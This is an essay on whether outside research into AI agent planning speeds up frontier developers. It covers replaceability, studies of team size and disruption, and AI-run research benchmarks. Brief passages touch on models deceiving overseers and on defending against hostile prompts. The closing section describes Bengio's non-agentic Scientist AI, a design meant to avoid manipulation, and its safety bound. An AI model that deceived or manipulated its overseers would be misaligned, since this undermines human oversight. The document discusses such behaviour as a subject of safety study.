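# Does Outside Research on AI Planning Speed Up Frontier Labs?

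## What outside planning research is and what a counterfactual claim says about it

In AI research, planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering where each would lead, before or while acting. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Universities, nonprofits and small independent teams regularly publish methods for making agents plan better. The companies that train the most capable models work on the same problem with far more money and computing power, and they can read everything the outside groups publish. Whether the outside work makes capable AI arrive earlier depends on what those companies would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

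### A bug, with and without planning

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the methods with an ordinary programming task. A software project has 242 automated tests, and one of them, which checks how the program reads dates, fails. A reactive agent traces the failure to a function called parse(), changes what it returns, sees the date test pass and submits the fix. But three other parts of the program call parse(), and a test that used to pass now fails. An agent that plans compares possible fixes before it changes the code. It predicts that changing the function's output would repair the date test but break the callers, while adding a default value would make all 242 tests pass. It adds the default value, runs the full set of tests and gets the result it predicted.

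A system's world model is the part that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of an action. In ANTE, the world model is inside the language model itself. Before each action, the model predicts whether the next check will pass and whether the command will run cleanly, and marks its forecast as trusted or not. Training rewards trusted forecasts that prove right and penalises those that prove wrong. Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69%, and Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, went from solving 25.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, to 57.2%. Forecasting accounts for only a small part of that gain, since the result was 6.2% above that of a comparison model with matched training and no forecasts.

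A world model can also cover software outside the project at hand. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, studied changes that pass every local test and then break some other service that depends on the changed code. They ran many such changes, recorded what broke, and trained a language model on the records. On artificial software systems held out from training, its predictions scored 0.571, against 0.431 for a conventional analysis that follows the known dependencies. (The measure, F1, combines how many predicted breakages were real with how many real breakages the model predicted.)

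Engineers can put planning inside a language model or outside it in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that runs around the model and splits tasks, calls tools and directs search. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold that saves the state of the project as the agent works, so that the agent can go back and try something else. A second language model scores each state and explains the score in writing. The program then picks the next state to continue from with a formula that favours high scores and rarely tried branches and penalises depth. When the search ends, several agents debate which of the finished fixes is best. Across five models, the method raised performance by a relative 23% without retraining, so a model that had fixed 20 bugs in 100 would fix about 25. Capability that existing models could already show with a small further effort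 to draw it out is called overhang.

In end-to-end training, developers train a model on whole tasks, and the model itself learns to plan. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* describes a model that learned to plan a search of many steps, and to backtrack when necessary, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the team argued that optimising directly for the desired outcome gives much better results than combining models that nobody trained for the whole task.

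If that is right, scaffolds should become outdated quickly, and some have. In 2024, a team from Princeton and Stanford released SWE-agent, a scaffold with special tools and interfaces for fixing bugs. A year later, the team judged much of this unnecessary because the models had improved. Its successor, described on PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, has an agent of about 100 lines of code and one tool, the command line. With Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model since superseded, it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports a similar result on a toy problem in modular arithmetic. A model trained to reason at greater length first matched, then overtook, a model that reasoned more briefly but was combined with a search procedure.

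A scaffold can still affect a model after it is discarded. *DCAS* (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on 576 recorded runs in which an agent planned before working, to make planning part of the model. An outside group's search code might therefore influence a frontier model that never runs it, by producing training data or by showing that search improves results.

### Who the groups are and why some of them worry

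A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outside group is a university, nonprofit or independent team that does not train frontier models. The SWE-Search team fits this definition well enough, with members at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Carnegie Mellon, the National University of Singapore, the Canadian institute Mila and Moatless AI. ANTE is less clear, because its lead author belongs to the University of Maryland but did the work as an intern at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, where the other authors work. Cases like this make it hard to say how much of the planning literature comes from outside groups.

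Most people who publish planning methods want agents to work better and would presumably be pleased to have sped up progress. But researchers who entered the field out of concern for AI safety fear that very capable agents will arrive before anyone knows how to control them, so they value every month before that happens. Safety and capability are hard to separate in planning research. A world model that steers an agent away from a destructive edit prevents an accident, but it also makes the agent better at long tasks. Companies will deploy a more dependable agent sooner and trust it with more.

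Some safety researchers therefore advise against such work, or advise keeping a strong result unpublished. Others think this is a mistake because one person's abstention barely changes the date and deprives that person of the hands-on understanding that good safety research needs. The usual reply is that most individual contributions to safety are tiny too, and nobody treats those as worthless, so the size of the effect matters even if it is small.

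### Two timelines

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work in question. A method's lead time is how much earlier it became available to frontier developers than it would have without the outside group. For example, if an outside group publishes a search method for coding agents in January, frontier developers begin using it at once, and a developer would have found the same method in July without the group's work, the lead time is six months.

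The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, and that the discovery's value is the value of having the information during that interval (quoted in Häggström 2014, *Superintelligence odds and ends V*). He says that having it early matters most when people use the result immediately or build other urgent work on it. A search method that a company can add to a commercial agent within weeks meets that condition far better than most theorems do.

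The speedup from the outside group's work is the number of days by which a given level of AI capability arrives earlier because of it. This is less than six months, because a capable agent depends on much more than one search method. Between January and July, the developers in the second timeline lack the method but still train larger models, collect better data and adopt dozens of other techniques. As a first approximation, the speedup is the lead time multiplied by the method's share of overall progress, so a method behind 1% of progress would turn a 181-day lead into a speedup of a little under two days. Researchers often express the size of such a contribution as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement as the new method. Part of even a small speedup may be lost again once easy improvements have been used up, and the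 share lost is called repayment.

The lead time starts when developers can use the method, which may be well after publication if nobody notices the paper. It can also differ between companies. If the developer that would have found the method in July would have kept it secret, its competitors would have waited longer, so the January paper gave them a lead time of more than six months. If one developer already had the method in a private codebase the previous autumn, the paper gave that company nothing new but helped its rivals catch up.

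A counterfactual estimate also depends on what is removed from the second timeline. Häggström uses the example of Parisi's conjecture, a mathematical problem. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof on the same day as Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced another. This is a case of multiple discovery, where two or more groups find the same result independently. Suppose that without either proof the world would have waited ten more years (a figure Häggström calls pure speculation). Removing one proof then changes nothing, because the other appears the same day, but removing both delays the result by a decade. Similarly, if two university groups publish the same planning method in January, each paper could have a lead time of zero while outside research as a whole has a lead time of six months. Adding up estimates for single papers therefore does not give the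 total for all outside planning research.

### Three claims inside "they would have found it anyway"

People who doubt that outside research matters often say that the developers would have found the method anyway. This can mean any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest counterfactual claim is that someone would have found the method eventually. This is true of almost any useful technique, and we can infer almost nothing about impact from it, because "eventually" could mean six weeks or fifteen years.

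A stronger claim is that someone would have found it soon. This limits how long the lead time could be, and evidence can support it, such as a rival paper a month later or a developer's records showing a half-finished version. But outside work can have an effect even when the lead time is short. In the two-timeline example, the developer finds the method only six months later, which most people would call soon, and the outside group still had an effect.

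Only the claim that publication made no difference puts the impact at zero. To defend it, someone would have to show that the frontier developers already had the method, that none of them ever used it or learned from it, or that later losses completely cancelled the early gain. Each of these can happen, but none follows from the developers being large, well funded and working on the same problem. Those facts make it likely that they would have found the method soon, and people usually conclude from this that publication made no difference, without justifying that conclusion.

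### Where the replaceability argument comes from

The same slide has a history in debates about how to choose a career that does good. Those debates popularized the idea of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have produced the same result. Todd (2012) wrote a thesis on it, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* In the best-known statement of the idea, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns the job down, someone slightly less able will take it and save perhaps nine. The difference Sophie makes is therefore one life a week.

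MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie refuses an engineering job at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it and the emissions will happen anyway. Similarly, a safety researcher with a promising planning method can say that a developer will invent it anyway. MacAskill conceded in a footnote that the real pattern of replacement can be considerably more complex. Whether it is right to contribute to something is also a separate question from how much the contribution changes. MacAskill discussed an older example from Bernard Williams, in which George is offered a job making chemical weapons and knows that a more zealous candidate will take it if he declines. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse.

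80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that Benjamin Todd helped to start, promoted the replaceability argument in its early days. Todd partly retracted it in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He wrote that the argument shows only that a person's true impact is less than it appears, not how much less. Even if the true impact is half the apparent impact, a large harm can still be large. He apologised for suggesting at times that direct impact is typically near zero, and worried that this had put people off useful jobs.

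In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd later expressed the idea as the ratio of actual impact to apparent impact. A doctor who saves 100 lives, 90 of which other doctors would have saved, scores 10%. Both men guessed at typical values. MacAskill supposed that half the benefit of a charity job would happen anyway, and Todd's hunch was that the effect of supply and demand in the job market was also about half. These guesses about jobs provide little evidence about search algorithms.

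One of Todd's points does carry over, and it weakens the claim of zero impact. If Sophie takes the charity job, the runner-up is free to do something else useful, and that counts as part of Sophie's effect. Similarly, when an outside group publishes a search method in January, the engineers who would have spent the spring inventing it can work on the next problem. Even perfectly replaceable research would therefore add to the total effort, which is a drawback for someone who wants agents to develop more slowly. Koehler objected in the same conversation that if there are only a hundred good openings, taking the hundredth frees nobody to do anything else useful. The equivalent at an AI company would be a shortage of compute, because engineers with spare time gain little if all their possible experiments are already queued.

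Research differs from a job because any number of companies can use the same method at once, and it stays in use whoever found it first. The argument about careers is about who fills the post, since a job has one holder at a time. The replaceability of research depends mostly on how long the next discoverer would have taken and how much the developers could do with the method in the meantime.

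## The case that frontier developers would find the methods anyway

For most planning methods, frontier developers are the most likely to find the method if outside researchers don't, because they sell agents and lose customers when those agents plan badly. The full argument that outside research is replaceable has several premises, and some fit planning research better than others.

### The premises

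Paul Christiano made the general argument in January 2023. At OpenAI he had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. He did this work to make AI safer, but critics said it had made AI more useful and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that he expected safety research to cause only a small part of total progress, because few people do it, they are not trying to speed AI up, and each extra researcher adds less when many are already at work. He also thought that the more commercially valuable human feedback became, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it anyway.

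The first premise, that outside researchers are few, holds for safety-minded groups. One participant in these debates guessed that more than ten people work on making AI more capable for each person who works on making it safe. The premise therefore suggests that these groups have a small effect, but it is weak evidence about outside research as a whole, which includes every university that works on agents.

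Christiano's point about aims doesn't fit planning research well, because he was talking about capability that comes as a by-product of safety work. ANTE and SWE-Search were meant to make agents solve more problems. An hour of such work should speed up progress on agents more than an hour spent studying, say, how models deceive their overseers.

Adding researchers to planning brings diminishing returns, as in other fields, because people who work on the same problem duplicate one another's efforts and compete for the same computers. Suppose a group of ten joins 1,000 people working on planning for agents. If output rises with the square root of headcount (an assumption for illustration, not a measurement), this 1% increase in headcount makes progress about 0.5% faster, and a year of the group's work brings later results forward by a little under two days. This estimate assumes the ten are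 average researchers, so it would be badly wrong for a group with an exceptional idea.

The last premise is that profitable methods attract many searchers, so if one developer doesn't find a method, another soon will. Christiano's critics answered that companies had underrated human feedback until ChatGPT's success showed its value. A method attracts searchers only when people can see that it will be profitable. In 2026 everyone can see that better agents will be profitable, so this premise is stronger for planning than it was for human feedback in 2018. It is weaker for a planning idea that looks unpromising until someone makes it work.

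In a later version of the argument, safety researchers did speed AI up in the early years, when hardly anyone else took general AI seriously and people from the safety community helped create the companies that now lead the field. Now that those companies pursue general AI openly and with enormous budgets, one more interested person adds far less. An opponent replied that most newcomers talk about general AI because it has become respectable, and that the few who work out for themselves what advanced AI will require still set the direction.

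The later argument seems right about the general direction of planning research. Developers already know that agents should learn to plan, since OpenAI has trained its deep research agent to do so. They could still learn from a specific method that is new to them.

### The determinist version

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take replaceability much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because each invention depends on earlier ones and someone soon makes it once those exist. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same aluminium smelting process an ocean apart. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency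 and the number zero after some 10,000 years of separation.

The authors also discuss technologies that societies seem to have refused. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think a fairer comparison is a technology with quick and overwhelming benefits. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

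All this evidence bears much more on whether a technology arrives than on when. In the essay's AI example, the authors infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They regard two years as a short gap, and it is short in the history of technology, but it is four times the six-month lead in the earlier example of a search method. The authors also accept that bans and barriers can delay a technology, and delay is the goal for someone who values every month before very capable agents arrive.

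*Are technologies inevitable* takes a more moderate position, arguing that the major technologies would probably appear eventually in any rerun of history, but that people can greatly affect their timing, order and details. In *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the Mechanize founders, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others, which he calls "differential development". Both positions imply that even if a technology is inevitable, its arrival date isn't fixed, though a single planning paper might still have little effect.

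Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil also have a commercial interest. They founded Mechanize, a startup that, according to its launch announcement (quoted in *You Better Mechanize*), develops "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" for automating the whole economy. It benefits if recruits and customers believe that nobody can stop automation. This does not make their argument wrong, and at least one person who followed their earlier writing thinks they held similar views before they started the company. But their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the people who join can change when automation happens.

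### What developers invest and what they keep secret

How soon a developer would find a planning method depends on how much effort it puts into looking. Companies publish totals for computing and data centres, but they rarely say how much goes to agents. A budget for planning alone would be hard to define, because an engineer who builds practice tasks for a coding agent may be doing planning research without calling it that. Staff numbers are hard to interpret for the same reason.

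Indirect evidence points to a very large effort by frontier developers. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, is a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's record capital spending. AI cannot improve itself this way without planning long series of experiments. Turing Post, citing The Information, describes an internal strike team at Google and a memo in which co-founder Sergey Brin told staff to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". He had prescribed 60-hour weeks in an earlier memo.

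Mechanize is a sign of demand. It builds training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent practises long tasks and a program scores the results. Developers who use these environments can train planning end to end without using a published planning method.

Brin's memo also suggests that some developers are further along than others. A company that believes it is behind on agents has more to gain from a published method than the leader does. Publication could save that company months of work while saving the leader no time.

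Outsiders cannot easily tell which case applies, because developers keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Secrecy makes the replaceability argument more plausible, since a developer may have been using a "new" method for a year before an outside group published it. But it also makes the argument almost impossible to check, so people who say that developers surely have a method already are usually guessing from the developers' budgets.

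### AI systems as the next discoverer

An AI system might also be the next to discover a planning method. If developers can use their own models to search for such methods, they may depend less on outside ideas and find replacements for them sooner.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. It uses eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip) and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, directed the same coding system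 without AI help in designing experiments. Models are compared with the best human attempt on each task.

A model scores 2 if it needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, and an average human run cost $9,123 including salary, so a developer could buy about 32 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt.

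If experiments limit a developer's progress, doubling their efficiency could shrink a six-month lead to about three months. But the models are mainly getting faster at reaching a good result. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The tasks also had clearer problems and quicker, more reliable scoring than most research does. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Planning for coding agents resembles the original tasks more than many fields do, because benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give researchers a score to aim at.

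Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model with web access check 540 of the AI submissions for novelty. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature. In the more efficient runs, most submissions combined published components and used each one essentially as published. The human experts did much the same. Of their submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% tuned a known recipe, 8% altered a component, and none invented one. The lack of invention may therefore be due more to the tasks and the 40-hour limit than to the models.

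This matters for planning because much of the outside work also combines existing methods. SWE-Search, for example, combined tree search with scoring and debate by language models. An AI system that is good at combining published methods might well have built something similar. But a developer using such a system still depends on someone to publish the methods it combines, and can test a new outside method within days of its publication. AI-run research therefore makes the next combination easier to replace, but it may increase the effect of a method that is really new.

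*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests more directly whether models reach the same ideas as human researchers. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models, across four fields, with papers that human researchers later published. The models matched ideas at only 18% of the human level. They took up the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Blinded expert reviewers gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that the models were not finding different ideas of equal quality.

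Models also do worse than people at judging proposals. Anthropic built a benchmark from cases where experienced safety researchers agreed on which research proposal was better. Fable 5 scored 60%, and human researchers scored 77%.

In another trial, researchers gave AI agents the central questions of unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. R&D World reports that the two AI papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and that reviewers criticised weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. Two papers are a small sample, but the trial is close to what the replaceability argument requires, which is someone else working on the same problem without seeing the original answer.

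*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These habits are poorly suited to finding a planning method whose first version fails. Fable 5.2 still averaged 82% when graded against the employee standard. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65% for the leading models, so the gap may be closing fast if the two rounds are comparable.

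Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. But on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

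Both statements could be true. Sustaining the same rate of AI progress has taken more and more effort, and AI assistance may now supply part of that effort without raising the rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. Given what Sekhon said about the investment thesis, his company has a reason to sound optimistic, so the measured result in the report deserves more weight than his statement.

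One explanation for the lack of acceleration is that AI speeds up only some parts of research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the slowest part then limits the overall speed. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project is only about twice as fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a gain of similar size on a single engineering problem, making a training script run faster. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

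Outside groups can use many of the same models as frontier developers. At $282 a run, a university team can afford experiments that once needed several specialists, so AI assistance speeds up the first group to discover a method as well as the next. Developers still have more computing power and access to unreleased models. The outsiders' lead time shrinks only if AI speeds up developers more than outsiders.

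Doing a piece of research now is worth less if AI will soon be able to do it anyway, and *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* applies this point to alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. A researcher who dismisses the harm of a planning paper because AI would soon have found the method should apply the same discount to the paper's safety benefits.

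### Why earlier still matters

Christiano himself thought that work could matter even if someone else would have done it later. He was sure that someone would eventually develop training from human feedback, but he wanted to do it sooner so that researchers could start on the harder problems that come next.

The same reasoning applies to people who don't work on safety. If an outside group publishes a search method six months early, safety researchers can start studying agents that use it six months early, and product teams can start building on it six months early too. It would be inconsistent to count only the first effect. Christiano, who counted both, guessed that his work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days and thought the safety benefits outweighed that.

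### When every group reasons the same way

Suppose ten university groups could each publish the same planning method in January, and a developer working alone would find it in July. Each group correctly reasons that its own paper makes no difference, because the other nine will publish. If all ten publish for this reason, developers still get the method six months early.

"Others will do it anyway" is a sound reason for an outside group only if the others would act regardless of what they expect everyone else to do. Frontier developers nearly meet that condition. They will train agents to plan no matter what universities decide, because their customers want such agents. So even if all ten outside groups agreed to wait, the groups could delay the method only until July.

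The other outside groups do not meet the condition, because their decisions depend partly on what their field considers normal, and each group that publishes helps make publishing normal. The developers' decisions also depend on one another. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. If every company believes this, each will hurry because it expects its rivals to hurry, and automation will arrive sooner than if they had expected one another to hold back.

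The right estimate therefore depends on who is deciding. A researcher with one finished paper can reasonably consider the effect of that paper alone, which in this example is zero. When a funder or safety organisation sets a publication policy for all ten groups, its decision affects the full six months.

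## The case that small groups can contribute pivotal ideas early

The estimate that ten researchers among 1,000 bring later results forward by a little under two days a year assumes the ten are average. People who expect more from outside research think the average is misleading, because a few ideas account for most of a field's progress and large organisations often overlook them.

### What follows from unequal ideas

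Suppose 1,000 researchers have one idea each per year, and the best idea is worth 1,000 ordinary ones. That idea accounts for about half of the year's progress. A group of ten has a 1% chance of having it. In a typical year the group supplies about 0.5% of all progress, but about one year in a hundred it supplies half. Its long-run average is 1%, the same as its share of the researchers.

Differences in how much ideas matter therefore make a group's contribution much harder to predict, but no larger on average. The average rises only if small groups are more likely to have the best idea than the same number of other researchers. If the group of ten had a 5% chance of having the best idea instead of 1%, its average contribution would triple to 3%.

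Large organisations neglect directions that don't fit their plans, which is one reason to expect better odds for small groups. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Google researchers led the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Google at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively, while OpenAI, then much smaller, did.

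An early idea can also redirect later researchers. Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, argue in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that the effect compounds. In the comments, they imagine a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. A commenter who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind replied that under steady exponential growth, compounding doesn't change how far a discovery moves a date.

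If an early discovery raises a field's total investment by 10%, from $20 billion to $22 billion, the total is still 10% higher ten years later than it would have been otherwise. At 20% growth a year, the rest of the field needs about six months to add 10%, whether in the first year or the tenth. The effect of an early idea grows over time only if the idea raises the growth rate, for example by persuading many researchers to abandon a slower approach.

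### Team size and disruptive work

The best-known evidence that small groups have better odds comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, Nature, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Its disruption index counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it but not the work it built on, because it has then displaced that work, and as developing existing ideas if they cite both.

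Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with at least one of its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is then (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author and adjusted for topic. However, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, which counts against applying the result to nonprofits that depend on grants.

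Later researchers have criticized the disruption index itself. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that anyone who cites the paper also cites one of them, which lowers the paper's score. Larger teams write longer reference lists, so their papers score lower even if their ideas are just as new. After adjusting for such differences, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that disruption rose very slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of 25.

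In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original result, which Wu had co-authored. They pointed out that the critics had counted only five years of citations, and that small teams' work often takes a decade or more to get noticed. When they reran the critics' model with citation periods of about ten years or more, large teams again looked less disruptive.

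That defence has not held up well. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, took 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from those by larger teams until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Large teams then scored as more disruptive over every period tested, from two years to thirty. Huang and Xie also built a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It ranked prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones at least 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index, depending on the prize. Average scores on the new index rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

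The new index also has a weakness, which is that it partly measures popularity. A paper scores well if far more people cite it than cite its references, and large teams' papers are more popular. Huang and Xie also didn't test patents or software. Still, the small-team advantage is no longer an established fact about science.

The advantage was never established for AI. In the preprint, the only fields that consistently broke the pattern were those, such as computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, as they do in AI. The database left out conference papers. The index is also based on the number of authors on a paper, regardless of how large their employer is. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, most of whom worked at Google.

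Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) come closer to the question by comparing universities with companies. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, they studied papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Papers by company teams scored 42% higher on the old disruption index and were more likely to become highly cited. In 2022, companies produced 25 notable state-of-the-art models, while universities produced two. But university teams combined earlier work in more unusual ways. Their median score on the study's measure of novelty in 2020 was 2.8 times that of company teams.

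University researchers may therefore be better placed to come up with unusual ideas, and companies to turn those ideas into something others adopt. Liang and colleagues also found that company teams disproportionately cite other company teams, so such an idea from a university may take a while to reach the people who could use it.

Moving to a company may make researchers less original. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, describes Jurowetzki and colleagues' study of 143,000 AI researchers. Those who moved from universities to companies later produced less novel, less disruptive and less cited work. This is consistent with the high scores of company papers if companies hire researchers who were already well above average.

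### A profitable method that others left alone

A single case can show that developers overlook valuable ideas, even if the statistics are unclear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, offered one in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that training with human feedback was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into AI. He said that no other developer focused on capabilities had built a system for such training in between, except Anthropic, which he set aside because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his case.

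His claim about other developers was slightly too strong. DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out. But Habryka said he would be more impressed by teams that did not trace back to the same few people, and one of Sparrow's authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier started OpenAI's team for training language models with human feedback.

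Christiano disputed how much the method mattered. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI had recently released two similar models, one with full reinforcement learning from human feedback and one without, and he thought the difference between them was modest. In his view, training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

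A few weeks later, they argued about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Early users got it to behave aggressively, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Habryka took this as evidence that the method determined whether a company could sell its product. Others replied that Microsoft had simply done a poor job, since older models trained without the method behaved better than Bing did.

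Even if Habryka is right about the method, the case gives mixed support to the idea that outside publications speed up frontier developers. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published the basic technique in 2017. If rival companies then ignored it for five years until a successful product changed their minds, publication alone did little for them. A university group that publishes a planning method can rarely launch a product with 100 million users. Developers who often overlook good ideas would take longer to find a method themselves, but they may also take longer to notice a paper about it.

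### Silence or steering

People who believe that a small group can have a large effect disagree about what such a group should do. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by Conjecture staff, concludes that safety researchers should not advance AI capabilities, or publish work that does, unless the case for it is overwhelming. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, knew the technique early. The Conjecture staff say that it took a few years to spread, that developers then began training models to reason this way, and that the delay drastically slowed progress.

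A commenter asked for evidence to support "drastically", and the essay gives none. Google researchers published their own well-known paper on the technique in January 2022, about a year and a half after GPT-3 came out. The players' silence, which was probably not deliberate, may therefore have delayed developers by about a year. That is much longer than you would expect from the replaceability argument for a trick so easy to try.

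The essay also points out that one group can release a method without anyone else's consent. Suppose ten safety groups each have the same risky result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. This is a good reason for groups to consult one another before publishing, and for a group inclined to publish to ask why the others have not.

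The opposite conclusion is that small groups should use their influence while developers are still deciding how to build AI. LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to do this with a design called Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed combining a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The system would estimate what is likely to happen without pursuing any goal. They hoped to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to choose this design instead of building ever more capable agents. When Bengio explained it to 80,000 Hours, the host remarked that his pitch suited staff at frontier AI companies.

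*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. Software first rewrites the training text so that a claim in a blog post becomes "this author claimed X", and the system has to estimate separately whether X is true. This should teach it to explain what people write rather than imitate them. Training then rewards the system only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it isn't directly pushed towards answers that manipulate people.

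The safety argument bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Among all possible predictors with a given training error, some fraction would be dangerous, and training might happen to favour those by some factor. The chance of ending up with one is at most the fraction times the factor. To illustrate, if one in a billion were dangerous and training made them 100 times more likely, the chance would be at most one in ten million. Bengio and colleagues argue that the real product is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, but this depends on assumptions they still have to test. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent someone builds around the predictor.

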